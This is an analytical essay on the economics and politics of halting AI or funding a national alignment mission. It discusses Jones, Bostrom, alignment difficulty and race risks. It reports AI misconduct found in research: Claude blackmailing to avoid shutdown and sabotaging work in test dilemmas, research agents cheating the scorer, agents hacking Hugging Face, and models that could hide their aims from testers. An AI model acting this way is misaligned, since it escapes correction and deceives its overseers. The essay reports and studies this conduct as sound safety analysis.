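| IFP's proposal for CAISI ($84 million) | 25 cents | 1 in 40 million |
| A mission at Apollo's share of GDP ($100 billion) | About $290 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 5% of GDP (about $1.4 trillion) | $4,250 | 1 in 2,400 |

Even ten years of the Apollo-sized mission would be worth the money if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.97%. But $100 billion a year spent on research that didn't reduce the risk would be worth nothing.

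Jones builds this into a fuller model. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending a year's GDP would cut that risk by a quarter, and no amount of spending could cut it by more than half. The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
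|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, because the job takes less money. Very ineffective spending isn't worth doing at all. Roughly, the first dollar is worthwhile only if

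*effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1*

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline. The spending can take place over ten years. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. Jones values the life a person will have left in ten years at about 120 years of income, so removing half of a 1% risk is worth 120 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.6. Multiplying effectiveness, years and willingness to pay gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which justifies a lot of spending. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the right amount to spend would be zero.

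Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. He chose his own range for how effective the spending would be, since nobody has measured how much alignment research lowers the risk. His model is therefore a good argument for finding out whether alignment research works, but a weaker one for spending 8.1% of GDP on it right away.

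A halt could also count as spending on safety. Jones compares AI with covid, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by doing less, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a ten-year halt cost 5% of GDP a year, or $42,500 a person in total, it would be worthwhile if it permanently reduced the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A halt that only postponed the same risk would be worth much less.

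### Growth against extinction

A halt could cost far more than 5% of GDP. If AI would otherwise raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a ten-year halt would leave people with less than half the income they could have had. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines whether avoiding that loss justifies a risk of extinction.

In the simplest version of the model, using AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing them all. A year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI costs 1% of that, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so people should continue. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra money, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the cost is 12% from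 the outset and they should never start.

When to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling your income adds the same amount to your wellbeing however rich you are. With the 1% annual risk, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing has an upper limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

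Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of extra money | Growth of 10% a year | The same, and half as many deaths | Unlimited wealth | The same, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
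| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds results like those in the top row unappealing. If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth isn't by itself worth a 10% risk of extinction. Halving the death rate changes the answer because it doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200 in his model, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The economic case against a halt therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

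These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. He finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who pause will get richer anyway.

### What waiting costs people now alive

The strongest argument about medicine comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing.

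He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never doing it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it works, he supposes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases the average person's expected lifespan if

*(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40*

That is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

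Waiting may make the launch safer, so a risk below 97% isn't enough reason to launch. In Bostrom's next model, which includes this effect, about one person in 40 dies each year, so a year's delay means 2.5% of people miss their chance of a much longer life. Suppose the risk is 50% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, to 45%. The work raises the average person's chance of a much longer life by 5 percentage points, and deaths during the year lower it by 2.5% of 50%, or 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worth it. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year of work raises that chance by only 1.9 points and deaths lower it by about 2, so it is time to launch.

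With Bostrom's death rates, and supposing that someone could launch a superintelligence today, the best waits for people now alive work out as follows.

| Starting risk | Waiting cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 5 years |

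It often makes sense to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, most people would die before the launch became much safer. Someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate should want to wait about nine years if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, but not at all if research cuts it by only a hundredth. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about this rate.

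Supporters of a halt therefore weaken their case when they argue that alignment research is progressing slowly. If it is, a halt adds little safety for people now alive unless a mission speeds up the research. MIRI's leaders avoid this problem only because they think the risk is close to 100%, in which case it can be best never to launch.

The length of the wait also depends on how much people value a very long life. Bostrom's simple model treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, but few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this, or for people caring less about the distant future, the waits usually get longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the nine-year wait would grow to about 20 years.

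By the same arithmetic, launching now with a 50% risk gives the average person 700 expected years of life. A ten-year halt that cuts the risk by a tenth each year gives about 910, while a halt that never ends gives 40. So the halt is better for people now alive unless it has at least a 24% chance of becoming permanent. Grace would put the chance far below that, and wolajacy would presumably put it far above.

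Bostrom suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely, rather than starting a long halt today. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use it to help with safety work, so he expects safety progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slow after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. The plan is close to Alexander's last-minute pause and has the same weakness, because whoever builds AGI first must be willing and able to stop. It also assumes that safety research will speed up during the pause. If OpenAI's president is right that its latest model may already count as AGI, Bostrom's pause could start about now. He would then disagree with many supporters of a pause mainly about how long it should last.

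He also considers a case in which new drugs cut deaths from ageing by 90% without AGI. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than die in ten years at today's rate. A halt that let companies keep using AI to develop medicines would therefore be much better for people now alive than one that didn't.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, responded angrily in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch than the young, because they are more likely to die while waiting. Häggström may simply think the risk is higher, but people can also care about more than their own expected lifespan.

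### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counted only people now alive. In an accompanying note, he says he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing existential risk, but set it aside and might never do it. He warns against choosing a date from the first analysis alone. In a later exchange about the paper, he accepted that wanting your children to have happy lives is a reason to wait longer, though wanting the same for your parents is a reason to hurry.

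Adding future people to the simple model makes the best wait much longer. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, suppose that for every living person, one future person will get a 1,400-year life if the launch succeeds and no life at all if it fails. If both count equally, the best wait rises from 9 years to 17. With ten future people for every living one, it rises to 39. Delay harms the living because they may die before the launch, but future people can receive the same benefits a few decades later, as long as humanity doesn't go extinct.

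Jones found what looks like the opposite. In his earlier model, with γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. This result assumes that the choice is now or never. If people can launch later, future generations get their longer lives without the extra risk. People who care a lot about the distant future should therefore worry about extinction and a permanent halt, but not much about a delay. Extinction is worse than a permanent halt, because people living under a halt could still change their minds.

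In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments shouldn't base policy on arguments of this kind. If future people count fully, the present generation might have to make extreme sacrifices for even a small reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already implies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. For alignment, that means a budget thousands of times larger than today's if the research works even moderately well. The same analysis is less favorable to a 40-year halt, since most people now alive would die before it ended. For the halt to be worthwhile to them, they would have to think the starting risk was very high, or care a good deal about the people who come after them.

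## Whether money and political backing can speed up alignment research

Jones's estimate of how much to spend on safety and Bostrom's estimate of how long to wait both depend on how quickly research reduces the risk. The case for a national mission also depends on whether more government funding would speed up the research. Some of it would surely go faster, since a laboratory with ten times the staff can run far more experiments at once. But the laboratory would still have to wait for earlier results before designing experiments that build on them.

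### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose that today's researchers would need ten years to solve alignment. Six of those years are work that people could divide among themselves, such as testing a hundred models for the same flaw. The other four are a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the number of researchers grows N times, the whole job takes

*10 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ N) years*

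| Number of researchers | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | None |
| Twice as many | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| Ten times as many | 4.6 years | 2.2 times |
| A hundred times as many | 4.1 years | Just under 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 2.5 times |

The first tenfold increase in staff saves more than five years, but all further hiring can save at most another seven months. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the speed-up can never exceed 1 divided by the share of the work that must be done in sequence. The limit is 10 times if that share is 10%, 2.5 times if it is 40%, and 1.25 times if it is 80%.

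The 40% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. But some alignment research is clearly sequential. Researchers can't test a remedy for a new kind of deception until they have a model that deceives people in that way, and they can't find out whether the remedy works on the next generation of models until somebody has trained one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, Hubinger (2025) worries most about training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world, as a chief executive does, because gathering money and influence helps with almost any such goal. In late 2025 he thought researchers had only just become able to study this in experiments, so more money in 2020 couldn't have paid for those experiments.

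Amdahl's law limits how much extra people can speed up the research, but each step can still get faster. If half of the four-year chain is thinking and half is waiting for models to train, AI systems that did the thinking ten times as fast would shorten the chain to 2.2 years. More computing power might shorten the waiting too, though some training runs take months even for the richest companies.

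In the same example, money would not be enough if superintelligence were three years away, because the chain takes four years whatever the budget. A government would also need the political backing to delay superintelligence. The delay would have to be seven years with today's number of researchers, or about 19 months with ten times as many, as long as the research could continue during it.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo could test

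The Manhattan Project shows what money can do when people can test the results. Nobody knew the best way to enrich uranium, so the project built plants for several methods at once. In 1944 measurements showed that its simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium made in reactors, so Los Alamos reorganised around a different design and tested it in the desert the following summer. NASA could also learn from failures during Apollo. After a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule, and two and a half years later NASA landed people on the Moon.

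Alignment doesn't have such a clear goal or such a decisive test. A better comparison might be the American campaign against cancer that began in 1971. Some of its supporters hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. The death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The money probably did a lot of good, but the results came decades late and didn't include a cure. Similar results would be a poor outcome for an alignment mission if superintelligence arrived in the meantime.

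Alek Westover, who favours a pause, thinks a Manhattan-style project on alignment would be politically easy but wouldn't reduce the risk enough, because nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough. That point also applies to a mission that works only on alignment, but some of his warnings about cutting corners in a race don't, because he has in mind a government laboratory that would also advance capabilities.

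If breakthroughs are unpredictable, that is also a reason to fund more attempts. Suppose each research team has a 2% chance of making the necessary breakthrough in a given year. If the teams' chances were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of fifty teams succeeds. They wouldn't be independent if all fifty teams had the same training and tried the same idea, so a mission would also have to fund teams with different training and ideas.

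### A method that people may be able to test only once

Testing a superintelligent system is especially hard because researchers might not get another chance after a failed test. Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) for situations in which an AI really could get away with going rogue. Researchers want to know how a system behaves in those situations, but they can safely test it only where it couldn't succeed. A misaligned system that recognised this would have good reason to behave well until its chances improved.

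Hubinger calls the resulting task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would need a training procedure they were confident in beforehand, even though they couldn't reliably check whether it had worked.

The Manhattan Project never fully tested the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima before using it. Its scientists trusted the design because the physics was simple and they had measured the parts. Succeeding on the first try like this requires a theory that makes reliable predictions, which alignment researchers don't have. One of the things Hubinger most wants is to build such a theory, which he calls "generalization science". It would predict how a model will behave in new situations from how its developers trained it.

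Researchers can come closest to rehearsing alignment by experimenting on "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned, much as biologists breed flies with a known defect. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can measure whether a method finds or removes it, as Transformer explains. But they have to think of a flaw before they can plant it, so a method that removes every planted flaw may still miss one that arises by itself in a much more capable model.

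The severity of the single-test problem depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, early failures are likely to be small, and developers can learn from them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did harm, but people survived and investigated the attack. If automated AI research produces several generations of progress in a month, there may be no small failures to learn from first.

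### How hard people think the problem is

Hubinger explains his view using a scale of how difficult alignment might be, drawn by Chris Olah, who also works at Anthropic. At the easy end, alignment is like building a steam engine. In the middle it is like the Apollo program, and near the hard end it is like settling P versus NP, a computer science problem that has been open for more than fifty years. Some people think alignment is harder still.

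| How hard alignment is | What solving it would take | What a mission could add |
|---|---|---|
| Like the steam engine | Fixing visible faults as they appear | Not much, since companies do this anyway |
| Like Apollo | Years of expensive work on problems people can solve | A great deal |
| Like P versus NP | Ideas that nobody has had yet | Better odds of finding one, but no promise of when |
| Impossible | Nothing would be enough | Evidence that people should never build superintelligence |

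People who expect alignment to come nearly by default argue that today's models mostly do what their users want, and that later ones will be much the same but smarter. Some compare AI to aviation, which became safe because engineers investigated each crash and fixed the cause. Hubinger partly agrees. He considers most current models pretty well aligned, and if he had to choose, he would probably pick the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. He has also lowered his estimate of the chance that training a model to predict text would by itself make it catastrophically misaligned, from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% by late 2025.

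However, he thinks the difficult problems haven't appeared yet. People can still read through what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, and the misaligned models that researchers have found so far have been easy to catch. Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. A weak model that plays a villain tends to copy the melodramatic, easily spotted villains of science fiction. A more capable one could work out how a real superintelligence with bad aims would act, and would probably hide its aims much better. The comparison with aviation fails here because an aircraft can't deliberately hide its faults from inspectors.

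Hubinger thinks there is a substantial chance that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, and somewhat doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that training models to pursue long-term goals would be catastrophic, and he still considers this the most worrying possibility. Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small" also falls somewhere in the middle of the scale of difficulty.

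Matt Lutz's essay *AI Alignment Is Impossible* appeared in April 2026 in Persuasion, the magazine that published Miotti's call for a treaty. Miotti says only that there is no technical solution in sight, and notes that Amodei himself has said people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. That leaves much to learn, but it doesn't follow that alignment requires learning all of it. Proving that alignment is impossible would mean ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of. One working method would be enough to prove that it is possible, but the single-test problem makes such a method hard to recognise.

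A national mission is worth most if alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is very easy or impossible, most of the money would be wasted, but nobody can tell how hard it is without doing a lot of the research.

### Progress on today's models

The most encouraging result of 2026 concerns a fault Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and compared how often each copy misbehaved. They measured the training data in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads.

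| What the examples contained | Amount of data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

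Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did best in a wider assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like examples improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

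A mission could learn two things from this. Better ideas helped far more than extra data, so money would have been useful mainly for paying people to try more ideas. A model can also pass a test because its developers trained it on something similar, without becoming much safer in general, so a government that paid for better scores would probably get a lot of models like that.

These experiments also used fairly old models, with misbehaviour that anyone could see. In December, seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that Anthropic hasn't turned one successful kind of training into a general method. It is consistent with the earlier result, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that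 some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

Progress also has to be compared with how fast the models are changing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than expected. Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, backed up Jacob Coxon in a September post that Smith reproduces. He said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to", and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Because Hubinger works on the problem and thinks the company is trying its best, his post is strong evidence that the best-funded researchers don't consider it nearly solved.

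### Alignment research by AI systems

If AI systems could do alignment research, a mission could have as many researchers as it could buy computing power to run. The best evidence that they can comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which reports an experiment at Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

They chose a problem that resembles people supervising a superintelligence. A weak model, the teacher, labels examples and makes many mistakes, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The goal is for the student to end up much better than its teacher. The score is the share of the gap that the student closes between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with perfect labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with perfect labels, a student that reaches 65% has closed a quarter of the gap.

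Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best result closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. They closed 97% of the gap. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. IFP describes the two results as performance improvements of 97% and 23%, but the figures are shares of the gap closed.

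The comparison somewhat favors Claude. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the AI agents had. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their score as often as they liked. So the experiment doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher hour for hour. But that hardly matters when an agent costs $22 an hour, because anyone who can afford one human researcher can afford several agents.

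How well the methods carried over matters more. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on computer code, which was still twice what people had managed. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only one method at that scale and suspect they set it up badly, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, though there is no evidence yet that these methods work there.

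The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on, but none of them predicted these tricks. They caught the cheating because they understood the task well, and researchers may not understand harder research as well.

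Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective score. Most alignment problems don't have one. Even in this experiment, researchers needed the right answers to calculate how much of the gap a student had closed, and people supervising a superintelligence wouldn't have them. Wen and colleagues hope that good methods for scored problems could train AI systems to judge work on problems without a score. That might succeed, but researchers would have trouble checking whether it had without the right answers.

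People would also have to check the results. For now, Wen and colleagues can do this in far less time than they would need to come up with the ideas themselves. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the research, a team could approve at most ten times as much research as it could do alone, however many agents it had. The limit would be lower if the agents' ideas became harder to understand, and both Wen and colleagues and Hubinger's argument about oversight give reason to expect that.

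Hubinger still calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but he doesn't think people can leave the hard problems for later. Somebody has to make sure the automated researchers are themselves aligned, and has to know enough about the problem to tell them what to work on. There may also be too little time at the end if companies are racing, which is the main danger for plans that save a lead for last-minute research.

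### People, computing power or ideas

People don't agree on how many alignment researchers there are in 2026, partly because they disagree about what counts as alignment. Partial figures suggest that the field has grown a lot but is still small. An online review of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering neural networks, and another 30–60 on other kinds of interpretability. In 2023, Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the entire field at about 300 people. Total funding is just as unclear, because AI companies probably spend the most and don't publish comparable figures.

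Alignment researchers lack different things depending on where they work. Those outside the AI companies need money, computing power and access to the newest models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs and the speed of AI development are putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models. A government could relieve these shortages fairly quickly, though providing access to models might require a law.

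Wen and colleagues at Anthropic say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. A mission could pay to train more researchers, but a student who starts a doctorate now will finish in about 2031. Hiring experienced researchers is faster, but if they come from AI companies' alignment teams, the total number of alignment researchers doesn't grow.

AI agents could fill some of the gap. At $22 an hour, the roughly $35 million in the Alignment Project's first round would buy about 1.6 million hours of their work, or about 800 people working full-time for a year. Work on frontier models would cost much more, because the experiment used small models that take under two hours to train. If labour does become this cheap, Wen and colleagues expect the shortage to move to designing measures of success that AI agents can improve on without cheating.

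Developing good measures and solving the hardest parts of alignment both require ideas, and it helps to try a variety of them. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine agents the same instructions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches. These agents closed almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, but did worse than agents that each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one. Telling the agents exactly what steps to follow also hurt their progress. A mission that chose one official approach and managed it closely might therefore waste much of its money.

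The companies may also be abandoning some long-term ideas. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey says it now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. For advocates of a mission, the earlier work is a better example of neglected research than RLHF, which companies adopted quickly. But the companies' researchers know the subject well, and they may have changed direction partly because the old approach was less promising. A government could reasonably fund some of the abandoned work without committing the whole programme to it.

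### What would count as success

Nobody can check whether alignment is solved in Carlsmith's sense until superintelligence exists. A mission would need earlier signs of success, preferably ones that sceptics had agreed to before the results came in.

One sign would be that researchers can find hidden flaws they didn't plant. An independent team could train many models, some of them misaligned in ways the testers had never seen, and ask the testers to identify and repair those. If the testers caught all of 50 planted flaws, the result would show with 95% confidence only that they would miss fewer than about 6% of similar flaws. Lowering that figure to 0.1% would require them to catch about 3,000 in a row. Money would help directly by paying for more models, but natural flaws might still differ from the planted ones, however many were tested.

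Reliable prediction would be stronger evidence. Before each new generation of models, researchers would publish how they expected it to behave in situations unlike those it was trained on, and outsiders would check the predictions. The field would fail this test today. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by several of their own results, including how well the advice worked, and Wen and colleagues predicted none of the cheating. If the predictions were right for several generations in a row, including some large jumps in capability, researchers would begin to have the kind of theory that let the Manhattan Project trust an untested bomb.

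The method would also need a low alignment tax, unless a government made careless developers use it.

Governments could find out much sooner whether money speeds up the research. The Alignment Project left about 40 of its shortlisted proposals without a grant. In a few years, independent reviewers could compare what those researchers and the funded ones achieved, without knowing who had received the money. The comparison would be imperfect because the funder presumably chose the better proposals, but it could fix this in a future round by drawing lots among proposals of similar quality. If the funded researchers achieved little more than the others, a government would have good reason to doubt that a budget a thousand times larger would solve the problem.

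## Whether a national mission would feed the race or concentrate power

Even if public money speeds up alignment research, a national mission could leave people worse off. It might turn into a project to build superintelligence first, or mostly produce methods that make AI more capable. A rival might take it for a bid for dominance and sabotage it. If it succeeded, whoever ran it could control an extremely powerful and obedient machine.

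### How a safety project could become a race

The best-known official call for a Manhattan Project on AI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission said AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", so it was asking for something close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can put on an order. The proposal was not about alignment, and neither of these measures concerned safety. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

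The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the project, didn't claim to have proof that China was ahead, but thought America should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked how the commission had weighed the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that there were risks to confront along the way. His preference for American control doesn't address whether any government could control AGI.

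In 2025 the commission urged a large programme to keep America ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). AI and chips were again among the main subjects of its 30 recommendations in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

Since the commission wanted a race from the start, its proposal doesn't show that a safety project would turn into one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a plan from the AI and national security firm Gladstone AI, is better evidence because Jeremie and Edouard Harris do worry about control. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national superintelligence project might work. They accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and they want a large budget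 for control research, protection for whistleblowers, and the option of not building superintelligence at all.

But their plan still aims for the United States to win the race. The country would actively delay China's progress, secure its own labs against spies, and only then push on towards superintelligence. Each year, the project would cost significantly more than the $300 billion that the largest data centre companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. To attract that much money, the government would let private investors profit from some of the models, which would give the investors a reason to want more powerful ones.

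Harris and Harris argue that a longer lead leaves more time to learn how to control superintelligence. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it also makes safety another reason to hurry. They write that the project would have to balance control research against "an imperative for speed".

A small grant fund doesn't have the means to build superintelligence. If Britain's Alignment Project spent its entire £27 million on chips at 2025 prices, it could buy about 1,100 H100s, which would need nearly three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If an American mission had Apollo's share of GDP and spent a tenth of one year's budget on chips, it could buy about 320,000 and perform as many operations in under four days. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These estimates leave out buildings and electricity,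 but they show how much more computing power a large mission could have. That power would be as useful for a race as for alignment experiments, so a large mission needs firmer rules than a small one.

### Which alignment research speeds up AI

Judd Rosenblatt considers it an advantage that alignment research can make models more capable. For people who want more time before superintelligence, the same fact is an objection. How serious it is depends on the kind of research. Nobody has measured these effects well, but rough judgements are possible:

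| Kind of research | Likely effect on capabilities |
|---|---|
| Training models to do what users ask, as RLHF does | Large, because it makes products better |
| Supervising models on work that people can't easily judge | Probably large, because companies could train models on harder tasks |
| Predicting how training shapes behaviour | Possibly large, because the same theory could help developers train for skill |
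| Working out what a network computes | Small so far, though it might suggest better designs |
| Monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour | Small directly, but companies could trust agents with more work sooner |
| Finding hidden flaws in deliberately misaligned models | Small |

A mission could favour the research near the bottom of the table. Companies have less reason to pay for it, so public money would also make more difference there. Harris and Harris say companies mostly use current control techniques to protect their brands, for example by stopping a model from saying anything controversial. The pair don't expect those techniques to work on superintelligence.

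But a mission couldn't avoid the top half of the table entirely. Supervising work that people can't judge is one of the central problems of aligning superintelligence, and a theory that predicts behaviour is probably the best hope of succeeding on the first try. Some acceleration is acceptable if the mission brings alignment forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward. Take the earlier example in which ten times as many researchers would solve alignment in 4.6 years instead of 10, and suppose superintelligence is six years away. Alignment would come four years too late without the mission, but would come first with it unless the mission brought superintelligence forward by more than 1.4 years.

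Success in alignment could also speed up AI development by making people less careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that apparent success in aligning AGI might make governments and companies complacent. They think this has already happened with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will always work.

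### Why a rival might sabotage it

Harris and Harris expect China to find out about any American superintelligence project, because nobody could hide its electricity use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would then try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

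Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country loses if its rival builds a superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it. If America loses control of one, China may be destroyed along with everyone else. If America keeps control, China is at its mercy. So China has good reason to disable an American project before it succeeds, and America has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

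They describe a ladder of attacks:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than it should.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

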